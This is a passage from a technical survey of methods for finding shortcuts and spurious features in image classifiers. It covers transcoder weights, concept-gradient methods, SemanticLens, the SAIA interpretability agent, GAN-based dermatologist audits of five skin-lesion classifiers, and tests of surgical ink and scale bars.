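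Once someone has trained the transcoder, its weights are the same for every image. Each feature s has directions that it adds to the residual stream, and each later feature t has a direction to which it responds. The global weight from s to t is the product of the two:

w(s → t) = (sum of the directions that s adds in the layers between s and t) · (the direction to which t responds)

A large weight w means that s would strongly activate t if s were present. But thousands of features share far fewer dimensions, so some directions overlap by accident, and features that rarely occur together can have large weights between them. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply w by the share of cases in which both features are active. To test this, they switched off the ten features with the highest adjusted weights for each of 50 classes. The accuracy of CLIP, a model that learned by matching images with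 captions, fell from 60% to 22%. When they used the raw weights to choose the features, it fell only to 48%.

To find shortcuts, they first identify the feature that most influences the logit for a class. For each earlier feature connected to it, they compare the connection's weight with how often the two features are active together in images of that class. They take the images from three datasets to reduce the bias of any one. A high weight combined with rare co-occurrence marks a shortcut, because the network relies on something that most members of the class don't have. An invented example for "freight car" shows how the rule works. A weight above 0.5 counts as high, and co-occurrence in less than 20% of the images counts as rare.

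| Earlier feature | Raw weight | Share of images with both active | Weight × share | Verdict from raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.8 | 90% | 0.720 | Valid |
| Sky | 0.1 | 85% | 0.085 | Not used |
| Graffiti | 0.9 | 15% | 0.135 | Shortcut |
| Grain in an open wagon | 0.7 | 5% | 0.035 | Shortcut |
| Fish scales | 0.8 | 1% | 0.008 | Shortcut |
| Railway track | 0.8 | 95% | 0.760 | Valid |

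The rule catches the graffiti, but it also flags the grain and the fish scales. The grain is a legitimate sign of an uncommon type of freight car, and the fish scales get their weight from an accidental overlap. Requiring the adjusted weight to exceed 0.1 would remove both false alarms, but it would also remove the graffiti if only 10% of the photographs had any. Chen and colleagues use the term "global weight" for both quantities and don't make clear which one the rule uses.

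The railway track is a more serious problem. It appears in nearly every photograph of a freight car, so the rule counts it as valid even though it isn't part of the car. For the same reason, the rule would probably count as valid the marker that appears on 95% of a hospital's pneumonia X-rays. The rule finds a shortcut only if the shortcut is uncommon in the reference images.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the rule on two classes, flagging graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both. Chen and colleagues don't report how many other features the rule flagged or how often it was wrong, and someone still has to look at the images to identify each flagged feature.

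Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the classifier's errors instead. They split its activations into concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each list of activations as a sum of non-negative amounts of concept vectors. For each misclassified image, they move the activations a step in the direction that would correct the error and see which concepts appear or disappear. If a network relies on water to recognise waterbirds, this step should add the water concept when the network has missed a waterbird and remove it when the network has mistaken a landbird for a waterbird.

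A concept's score is the average of two rates. Suppose the step switches the water concept on in 30 of 40 missed waterbirds and off in two, for a net rate of 0.70. In 20 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, it switches the concept off in 12 and never on, for a rate of 0.60. The score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use. On Waterbirds, the concepts above this threshold were mostly background. Suppressing the top concepts improved accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and up to 10.4 on CelebA.

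The method needs correct class labels and some errors to analyse, so it could miss the water behind the mergansers, as could the debugging tool VibE.

### Searching a network by name

These methods each start from a class or an image. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead set out to catalogue a network's components, mainly its neurons. For each neuron, their program collects the images that activate it most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops them to the part that matters to the neuron. A foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) converts each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron.

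Models such as CLIP place text and images in one vector space, where the vector for the word "watermark" lies close to those of pictures with watermarks. A developer can type a word and find the neurons whose vectors are most similar to it. The search subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty text, so that a neuron doesn't score well merely for being close to everything. Developers can also use these vectors to label neurons from a list of concepts, group neurons with similar meanings and compare two networks. In one ResNet50, researchers found over a hundred neurons related to dogs.

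For an audit, a person writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. The program finds each neuron's highest similarity to any concept on either list and calculates how much the neuron contributes to the class in question. An important neuron that matches the spurious list is a warning, and one that matches neither list needs a closer look.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. The researchers translated it into concepts that a photograph can show:

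| Letter | Concept |
|---|---|
| A | Asymmetric lesion |
| B | Ragged border |
| C | Blue-white veil |
| D | Large lesion |
| E | Crusty surface |

The last translation is loose, because "evolving" refers to change over time, which a single photograph can't show. They added concepts for harmless moles and other skin diseases, as well as known spurious ones such as hair, plasters, rulers and reddened skin.

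The network had neurons for the blue-white veil and for irregular streaks, both signs of melanoma, and for the regular borders of harmless moles. It also had neurons for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the "other" class, and rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". So the network had learned some of the signs dermatologists look for, but it did not meet the stricter requirement of using only those signs.

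The researchers then removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output because those neurons matched spurious concepts. Accuracy improved somewhat on images without such artefacts, but the network remained very sensitive to the artefacts. When the researchers tinted skin red, the network's accuracy on images without melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artificial artefacts made the network much less sensitive.

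The fall is also unexpected, because if red skin counts as evidence for "other", a red tint should make the network more likely to classify a harmless mole correctly. Perhaps an artificial tint affects the network differently from real inflammation, or other neurons respond differently to redness. Either way, the names and importance scores did not predict what the network would do with an altered image. Researchers have also tested skin classifiers by altering photographs directly.

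### Why the names can mislead

A name describes a component well only if the component has one meaning. If half of a neuron's images show rulers and half show hair, their average vector lies between the two and may match neither word. Dreyer and colleagues found several neurons like this in an ImageNet network of the same type as their melanoma classifier. Their method detects such neurons by dividing each neuron's images into two groups and measuring how far apart the groups are, but it doesn't separate the two meanings.

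Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features that each have one clear meaning, and they help. Even so, researchers who named 6,600 of these features needed one category for features with several meanings and another for features that nobody could interpret. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to things like the narrow space between two objects, which a person can recognise with some effort but would hardly think to look for.

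Other parts of a network get no name. The autoencoders in the residual replacement study could leave up to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the circuits represent this remainder as an error term in each layer. Attention, which moves information between patches, appears only indirectly in both kinds of circuit. Unknown shortcuts may be most likely to occur in these unnamed parts. When Dreyer and colleagues examined neurons that contributed to the class "ox" but matched none of their labels, they found one each for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which were shortcuts. Vitry and colleagues had a milder naming problem on CelebA, where gender is the known shortcut for hair colour. The concepts they found affected the output but correlated only weakly with gender, so it isn't clear what to call them.

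The labels also depend on the model that supplies them. For the skin images, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained on skin lesions. If such a model had learned to associate rulers with melanoma, it might place a ruler neuron near the valid melanoma concepts, and the audit would then wrongly count it as valid. Features with similar labels can also have different functions. Zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped fish lie close together in CLIP's embedding space, yet a classifier may use them to tell the two animals apart.

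Another objection to sparse features in general is that more than one set of them can describe the same activations. The residual replacement study cites two 2025 papers on this problem among its limitations, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* and *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. In an invented example, the activations are (1, 0) for a wall with graffiti, (0, 1) for a plain freight car and (1, 1) for a freight car with graffiti. One autoencoder might learn the features "graffiti" and "freight car" and represent the third image as their sum. Another might learn a separate feature for each image. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the second is sparser because it uses only one feature per image.

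A developer can switch off the graffiti feature in the first autoencoder. The second has no feature for graffiti in general, and switching off its "painted wall" feature doesn't affect graffiti on freight cars. Two auditors examining the same network with different autoencoders could also produce different lists of features. They would be more likely to agree if they recorded how graffiti in an image changes the network's output, since that doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

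### What a full list adds

The graffiti finding proves that a classifier has at least one fault, but it doesn't show how much of the classifier has been examined. An inventory of neurons can give a rough estimate. Suppose that, for one class, neurons with valid names account for 60% of the total importance, neurons with spurious names for 15%, and unnamed neurons for 25%. If the labels are right, the spurious share is between 15% and 40%. Nobody has established how large a share is acceptable, but an auditor who permits at most 20% couldn't approve the model yet and would next examine the unnamed neurons, starting with the most important.

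An auditor can also start with a requirement, such as avoiding racial bias, instead of a suspicion about a particular class. Dreyer and colleagues searched their ResNet50 for "person" and found a neuron for dark skin. Its connections showed that the network used it to recognise steel drums. Looking up a sensitive feature and listing the classes that use it can reveal biases like this one, which few people would think to test for. When the researchers checked 26 more classes against lists of valid concepts, they found that every class relied on some spurious or background feature.

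Inspecting neurons can also reveal features that a network lacks. The ResNet50 had no neuron for Angus or Hereford cattle, which suggests that it needs more training images of these breeds. An auditor could likewise check whether a melanoma classifier has neurons for the signs that dermatologists consider essential. However, failing to find a neuron for a feature is weaker evidence than finding one, because a network can spread a feature over many neurons.

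Lists that look complete can also have large gaps. The earlier search that produced the Salient ImageNet dataset reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found using stricter criteria. Yet it reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "freight car". The two searches used different networks, which explains part of the disagreement, but an auditor with only one of the lists could not have known what it lacked.

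The entries an inventory does contain still need testing on images. Dreyer and colleagues tested those for "ox" by generating pictures of palm trees, Indian people and carts, with no ox in them. Pictures with only one of these features rarely confused the network, and the AUC stayed above 0.98. When they combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely labels for more than half of the pictures. Someone who had found only the palm trees would have tested them alone and concluded they were nearly harmless.

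## An automated agent that tests hypotheses about a classifier

To test whether palm trees alone could make a network classify an image as "ox", Dreyer and colleagues had to choose which pictures to generate and interpret the scores themselves. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model that does this work, the Self-Reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA). SAIA designs and runs small experiments on a classifier, then reports in a sentence or two which image attribute affects the score. It automates the hypothesis testing that most of the practitioners in the Delft interviews skipped.

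### How the agent works

The agent receives a classifier and the name of a class, such as "suit". It writes Python code that can retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures with the highest scores for that class, generate new pictures from a description, edit existing ones, summarise what several pictures have in common, and obtain the classifier's score for any picture. A run has five steps:

1. The agent examines high-scoring pictures and lists attributes that might explain the scores.
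2. It generates or edits pictures to test those attributes.
3. It compares the scores, revises the list and runs more tests until it settles on a conclusion.
4. A separate language model uses the conclusion to write descriptions of 20 new pictures. All of them show the object, but only ten have the suspected attribute. An image generator makes the pictures and the classifier scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the agent reports its conclusion. Otherwise it receives the new pictures and their scores, and starts another round.

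Li and colleagues call the last two steps self-reflection. They allow up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. If no conclusion passes, the agent reports the one that best matched the scores.

An earlier agent by some of the same researchers, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA, 2024), also ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, but it didn't check its final conclusion on new pictures.

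Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a suit detector. The table shows some of the scores from its two rounds.

| Round | Pictures tested | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest-scoring pictures | 0.82, 0.79, 0.75 |
| 1 | Black suits | 0.75, 0.63, 0.22 |
| 1 | Suits in corporate settings | 0.83, 0.39, 0.76 |
| 1 | New pictures to check "corporate settings" | Mixed, from 0.32 to 0.77 |
| 2 | Suits seen at 45 degrees | 0.65, 0.63, 0.35 |
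| 2 | Men and women in suits | 0.60, 0.34, 0.35 |
| 2 | New pictures to check "male wearer", expected high | 0.75, 0.65, 0.72 |
| 2 | New pictures to check "male wearer", expected low | 0.27, 0.19, 0.17 |

After the first round, the agent concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. That conclusion failed the check because some corporate pictures scored low and some others scored high. In the second round, the agent concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. The scores shown for the final check average 0.71 for the pictures expected to score high and 0.21 for the rest, so the conclusion passed.

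The image generator may have contributed to the first mistake. Li and colleagues found that it almost always draws a man when given the description "a person wearing a tie". If most of the office pictures also showed men, the agent would have had trouble separating the effect of the setting from that of the wearer.

### Models with a built-in dependency

To measure how often the agent is right, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors with known dependencies. They did not train these on biased images. Each one combines two existing networks, one that detects an object and one that detects an attribute. For a bird detector that depends on a beach, the score for an image x is

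- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if there is no bird;
- O(x), the first network's score, if there is a bird on a beach;
- (1 − α) × O(x) if there is a bird somewhere else.

The number α sets the strength of the dependency. When O(x) is 0.89, a bird on a beach scores 0.89, but a bird in a forest scores 0.445 if α is 0.5 and 0.089 if α is 0.9. The last score is as low as that of a picture with no bird.

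The attributes include the object's colour and material, its surroundings, its state (such as an open umbrella), and the age or gender of the person with it. Some detectors reverse a common association, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly to suits worn by women. These detectors test whether the agent is observing the detector's behaviour or repeating a stereotype.

The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 generated pictures for which the agent's description correctly predicts a high or low score from the detector. According to the description, ten of the pictures should score high and ten should score low. If nine of the first ten score high and seven of the others score low, the result is 16/20, or 0.80. A description unrelated to the detector's behaviour would average 0.5.

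The predictiveness score generally rose from round to round, for both strong and weak dependencies. SAIA outperformed both a method that only describes the highest-scoring pictures and an agent like MAIA with the same tools. It also outperformed the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more attempts.

The predictiveness score doesn't directly measure whether a description names the right attribute, so a language model also compared SAIA's descriptions with those of the other methods and chose the one closer to the truth. With strong dependencies, it preferred SAIA's in 59% to 62% of comparisons. The model had to choose even when both descriptions were right, which can make SAIA's advantage look smaller than it is. For example, if SAIA did better on 20% of the detectors and tied on the rest, it would win 60% of the comparisons if the model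 split the ties evenly.

Ten more detectors depended on two attributes each. Five gave a high score only to objects with both attributes, such as wooden benches on a beach. SAIA found both attributes for four of these five, and the MAIA-like agent for none. For the other five detectors, either attribute was enough for a high score, and SAIA found both attributes for only one of them. This second kind of dependency is hard to find because removing the beach from an image of a wooden bench doesn't change the bench's score. SAIA also tends to stop once it has found one attribute.

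The benchmark is easier than real auditing in that most of its detectors have a single dependency that a short phrase can describe. It also contains no unbiased detectors. The agent's instructions are to reveal biases, and it reports its best guess even when every conclusion has failed the check. Nobody knows how often it would report a bias in an unbiased classifier.

### Findings on widely used models

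Li and colleagues also ran the agent on CLIP and on YOLOv8, which locates objects in road scenes. They then checked the conclusions on real images with and without each attribute. The table gives average scores.

| Model and target | Attribute that raises the score | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
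| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All four differences have the same direction in real images, but their sizes change a great deal. The gap for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, and a fifth finding, about wine glasses in CLIP, shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. CLIP's scores measure the similarity between an image and a phrase, so whether a gap of 0.02 changes the label depends on the scores for other phrases.

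The result for pedestrians is more worrying, because people also cross roads where there is no marked crossing. However, pedestrians away from crossings may be smaller in the picture or partly hidden, so the missing crossing may not explain the whole drop from 0.49 to 0.07.

Li and colleagues leave it to practitioners to decide whether a dependency is harmful. A classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult is a teacher, but someone who uses CLIP to find pictures of teachers may still want those taken on school trips.

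### What developers and auditors learn from it

The agent describes the classifier's behaviour in a sentence, stating which attribute matters and roughly how much the score changes, and provides the pictures and scores that support it. The agent needs only the scores, so an auditor could use it on a model whose weights are secret. For the same reason, it can't identify which part of the network is responsible.

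MAIA could also study individual neurons. MIT CSAIL's project page for MAIA, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), describes a network trained to recognise four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. MAIA selected final-layer neurons that each responded to a single breed regardless of background. The researchers trained a new classifier on those neurons alone, still using the biased images. On images with scrambled backgrounds, its accuracy came close to that of a network fine-tuned on balanced data.

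A developer can still use SAIA's sentence to find a possible repair. If a suit detector gives higher scores to men, the obvious next step is to collect pictures of women in suits. The generated pictures with and without the attribute might also serve as the examples that repair methods such as P-ClArC need, although Li and colleagues didn't try this. The developer also has to count how often the attribute occurs in real images, because the generated ones don't show its frequency.

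An auditor can use a confirmed dependency as grounds for rejecting a model, but approving a model is harder because the agent does not have to test a fixed list of attributes. The software can export a log of every experiment, so the auditor can see what the agent tested. However, an agent that reports a harmless preference for red buses may never have checked whether the detector also fails at night.

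Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, starts from such a list. A program generates images while varying named factors, such as lighting or background, independently of each other. For each factor, the audit computes

F = variation between groups / variation within groups

where a group contains all images with the same setting of the factor, and the variation is in the classifier's error on each image. F is about 1 if the factor makes no difference.

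In one experiment, the classifier had to name computer-drawn shapes. Its training images linked each shape perfectly to a horizontal position and showed only a few orientations. The audit detected both faults, with an F of 2.1 for position and 45.9 for orientation. But size (5.8) and vertical position (1.5) were also statistically significant. By the paper's rule, these should count as shortcuts too, but the results don't list them. Like SAIA, the method needs a measured false positive rate.

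The advantage for an auditor is explicit scope, since the report can name the factors tested and treat everything else as untested. Sarkar used only computer-drawn images, where a program can change one factor without affecting the rest. An auditor could combine the two methods by adding the factors from the agent's hypotheses to a list of required factors and testing them all.

### Where the agent can go wrong

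The agent can only test attributes that the language model proposes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's prior beliefs may narrow its hypotheses and lead to confirmation bias. They think this explains why the agent did worse on detectors with reversed age and gender associations, although it still improved over the rounds. Its hypotheses were quite varied, with an average similarity of 0.073 compared with 0.094 among the true descriptions of the 130 models. But a varied list can still omit the right attribute, such as the blue strips beside the aeroplanes in the PASCAL VOC experiment. Those strips came from how researchers had prepared the images, so ordinary aeroplane photographs would give an agent little reason to test for them.

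Candidates could come from the training data instead. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it also supplies a rule that a computer can check on any text. Such rules are much harder to write for images, because a pattern such as "a blurred background" has no simple definition in pixels. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) instead trains the questioning agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, so that it adapts its questions to the model being tested. The paper studies models that answer questions about images rather than choose from a fixed list of labels.

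Image generation can introduce errors. Li and colleagues tested how the agent handles them by replacing half of its image descriptions with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. The agent detected the problem in 80% of these trials and changed its approach or ignored the pictures. In a second test, they biased the generator towards men or women to varying degrees while the agent studied a tie detector that depended on men. The agent found the dependency every time, but needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men.

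Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, though. A generator that adds children whenever it produces a classroom would be harder to catch, and generating more pictures wouldn't help if they all had the same flaw. The problem is probably worse in medicine. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a generated counterfactual reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about how such images look. Researchers have measured side effects of this kind in edited skin images.

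SAIA's developers seem to have run all the published tests of it on image models. The closest check on the general approach is *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which concerns language models and shares three authors with the SAIA study. It tested an agent built to explain the parts of known circuits. The agent did about as well as a language model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once, and results varied substantially between runs. *automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that tested its hypotheses but only matched a simpler tool.

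Haklay and colleagues also found that their language model could reproduce one of the published circuits from memory and guess the outline of another without experiments. Guessing could raise SAIA's results too, because many of the dependencies in its benchmark imitate well-known biases. For example, anyone would probably guess that a surfboard detector relies on the beach. The reversed detectors provide some protection against this, but the comparison doesn't include a language model that guesses from the object's name alone.

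Variation between runs matters more to an auditor than to a developer. If one run has a 60% chance of finding a particular shortcut, three independent runs have a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of finding it at least once. If the language model never proposes that shortcut, the chance stays at zero regardless of the number of runs. More attempts also create more opportunities for error. If each wrong conclusion had a 5% chance of passing its check, the chance that at least one of ten wrong conclusions would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

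Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card. At two to four rounds per class, testing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take between two and eight weeks on one card and cost roughly $600 to $1,200. The first manual inspection by Neuhaus and colleagues covered the same classes in 13 hours, not counting the computation done beforehand. *AnyBottle* (2026) applies MAIA to a narrower task, naming individual visual concepts inside a network. It uses vision-language models that run on local hardware, so there is no fee for a commercial model, and allows the agent up to 25 rounds before it must answer.

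## Dermatologists auditing five skin-lesion classifiers

SAIA relies on a language model to propose attributes. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) relied on dermatologists instead. They studied how five classifiers separate melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. For each classifier, they trained image generators to alter pictures of skin until the classifier's output changed, then asked two dermatologists what was different about the altered pictures.

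### The classifiers and the images

The preprint of the audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the five classifiers.

| Classifier | What it is |
|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of an academic classifier that its authors called "dermatologist-level" |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier, a later version of which received approval for use in Europe |
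| Scanoma | Smartphone app for the public |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app for the public |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller replica of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition |

The method requires a classifier's weights because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the classifier. The researchers got the two apps' weights by unpacking their installation files. The developers of several other well-known classifiers refused to share their weights, so the audit doesn't cover them. An outside auditor might well be refused too, and would then need a method like SAIA that uses only the classifier's scores.

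The pictures came from two collections. ISIC supplied 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. Fitzpatrick17k supplied 889 clinical images, which are ordinary photographs. The researchers used a third collection, DDI, only to measure performance. It has 282 photographs covering a wide range of skin tones, and none of the classifiers had trained on them. No classifier performed satisfactorily on DDI, which gives an auditor reason for caution but doesn't show what went wrong.

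### How the generator learns to alter an image

The generator G takes an image x and a target level c from 0 to 9. At level 0, G should produce a version of the image for which the classifier's melanoma output is between 0 and 0.1, and at level 9, one for which it is between 0.9 and 1. The classifier f stays fixed while G learns. A second network, the discriminator D, learns at the same time to score real images higher than generated ones. Two networks trained against each other in this way are called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

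DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, gives the quantity that G minimises:

L = L_GAN + 3 × L_rec + L_f

L_GAN = −E[D(G(x, c))]

L_rec = E[‖x − G(x, b)‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), b)‖₁]

L_f = E[KL(t ‖ f(G(x, c)))]

E is the average over images and target levels, b is the level that matches the classifier's output on the original image, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The target t is the midpoint of the requested range, or 0.95 for level 9.

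L_GAN is low when the altered image looks real to the discriminator. L_rec keeps the altered image close to the original in two ways. If someone requests the level that the image already has, G should return it unchanged, and if G alters an image and then receives the result with the original level, it should restore the original. L_f is low when the classifier's output p is close to the target:

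KL(t ‖ p) = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

With a target of 0.95, an output of 0.60 gives a penalty of 0.333 and an output of 0.90 gives 0.017.

The researchers chose the weight of 3 on L_rec by eye. They lowered it from the 100 suggested by the technique's inventors until a person could see the changes while the picture still resembled the original.

They made a more important change to the discriminator. In the original technique, D judged whether an image looked like the real images that get a particular output, so G could learn to add anything common in melanoma images, whether or not the classifier used it. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a classifier on ordinary skin images, then added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training set. Although the classifier had not been trained on images with the dot, the original technique altered the dot when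 it changed an image from benign to malignant, and an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it. The new discriminator judges only whether an image looks like any real skin image, and with it G did not alter the dot.

That is good evidence for the change, but it comes from one conspicuous artefact. Attributes that nearly always occur together in real skin could still change together, because a picture with only one of them might not look real.

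### From pairs of images to a list of attributes

The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier and image collection, and each took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The audit then had four steps:

1. For each original image, generate a benign version (level 0) and a malignant version (level 9).
2. Discard pairs that fail to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold, and pairs in which either dermatologist sees an obvious artefact.
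3. Show the remaining pairs to both dermatologists separately and in random order, without revealing the classifier or which version is which. They say which image looks more like melanoma and what differs between the two.
4. Count how often they name each attribute, and in which direction it differs.

The dermatologists compared the two altered versions with each other rather than with the original. If a generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the blur doesn't count as a difference.

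The final set had 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours on them. An original stayed in the set only if its pairs passed screening for all five classifiers. This makes the classifiers comparable but excludes any lesion on which even one generator failed.

For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one attribute. The dermatologists used this list for the remaining pairs and could still add to it. The thesis lists 45 attributes for the dermoscopic images alone.

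Each attribute has a benign score and a malignant score, which are the shares of all readings that mention it in that direction. The researchers assigned a direction only if its score was more than twice the other. Suppose two readers each examine 100 pairs and, between them, report more hair in the benign version 50 times and in the malignant version 20 times. The scores are 0.25 and 0.10, so hair counts as a benign attribute for that classifier. If they had reported more hair in the malignant version 30 times, hair would have no clear direction.

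### What the classifiers responded to

| Attribute | Effect on the melanoma output | Established sign for dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Higher, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually higher | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of dark lines) | Higher for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Higher, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
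| Darker surrounding skin | Higher in clinical images | No |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No, but they can indicate sun damage |
| Hair | Usually lower in dermoscopic images, sometimes higher in clinical ones | No |
| Prominent grooves in surrounding skin | Lower for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pinker image | Lower for DeepDerm, higher for Scanoma | No |

Lesion darkness ranked first for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers had therefore learned something that doctors also use. The classifiers differed most in how they responded to the surrounding skin and to the colour of the whole image. Four of the five had the same task, so task can't explain most of these differences.

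ModelDerm differed from the other four classifiers. It was trained only on clinical images, and on dermoscopic images it treated darker lesions as more benign. Its outputs on those images agreed with the dermatologists' impressions less often than expected by chance. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers were more accurate, so an auditor who chose a classifier by its agreement with dermatologists would not have picked the most accurate one.

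The counts are less precise than they look. DeGrave reports that the two readers usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. A count also combines several factors, including how many images an attribute is relevant to, how sensitive the classifier is to it and how easily a person notices it. A tired reader might miss a slight change in tint even if it has a large effect on the output.

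The researchers also applied the method to individual errors. Scanoma labelled one benign lesion malignant partly because it was dark and had an atypical pigment network. The dermatologists said they would have sent that patient for a biopsy. Scanoma labelled another benign lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, and no dermatologist would have made the mistake for that reason. Both cases are false positives in an accuracy table, but only the second suggests a fault in what the classifier learned.

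### Testing colour directly

The researchers wanted to confirm their findings by changing one attribute at a time. They couldn't do this for most attributes, because no existing technique could reliably add, say, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. Colour was an exception, so they shifted the tint of all 20,260 ISIC images in many directions, keeping the lightness constant, and recorded how the outputs changed.

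The results matched the dermatologists' reports. Making images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma output and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change for any tint was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. With an illustrative decision threshold of 0.5, a drop of that size would move a lesion from 0.60 to 0.43, changing its label from malignant to benign. Cameras apply similar colour shifts when they correct for the colour of the light, so the same mole could get different labels under different lighting.

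The darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions was harder to interpret, because it could represent skin tone, dim light or a camera setting, and the generator doesn't separate these. The preprint suggested that the darkening might help explain why such classifiers do worse on dark-skinned patients. The thesis describes a follow-up in which the researchers changed the brightness of the clinical images in three ways, and the conclusions varied considerably with the method. DeGrave therefore claims more cautiously that either explanation would be worrying and that further studies have to settle the question.

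### What developers and auditors could do with the list

The developer of DeepDerm or Scanoma could correct every image's colour balance before classification, or vary the tint at random during training so that it no longer predicts the label. For SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin, the obvious step is to add images of dark skin with and without melanoma. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that revealing an incorrect association with hair would give developers a chance to correct it. DeGrave and colleagues did not retrain any of the classifiers, so these repairs remain untested.

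Some attributes don't require repairing the classifier. Hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots can indicate years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. A classifier may use these attributes if the associations hold among the patients it will be used on.

An auditor could use the list to choose groups of images to test separately. DeGrave and colleagues advise regulators to check that the evaluation images resemble those the device will receive, and to compare performance across cameras, lighting and skin tones. For ModelDerm, an auditor could restrict approval to clinical photographs. But the audit sets no limit on how strongly a classifier may respond to tint or hair, so an auditor cannot pass or fail a classifier on the list alone. Good performance at a second hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the same shortcut can work there too, as the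 same research group had found with COVID-19 X-rays.

### Surgical ink, a shortcut that somebody suspected

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before they remove it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues suspected that this ink might affect a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they compared its outputs on image sets of 130 moles and melanomas with and without the ink.

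The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and lowered its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly calls benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Of 100 harmless moles, it would wrongly flag about 16 without ink and about 54 with it.

The researchers marked real skin with ink, so they didn't need a generator, which could have changed the lesion as well. They also didn't need the network's weights or a list of attributes. The result is easy to check against a requirement. For example, if an auditor allowed ink to lower specificity by at most five percentage points, this network would fail by a wide margin. People who use the network can photograph lesions before marking them, and developers can add photographs of marked moles to the training set.

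Winkler's group later ran a similar test with scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many dermoscopic images. According to an abstract in Physician's Weekly, four of the scale bars they superimposed reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network labels every harmless mole a melanoma. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas the network catches, did not change significantly, so someone who checked only for missed cancers would not have noticed the problem.

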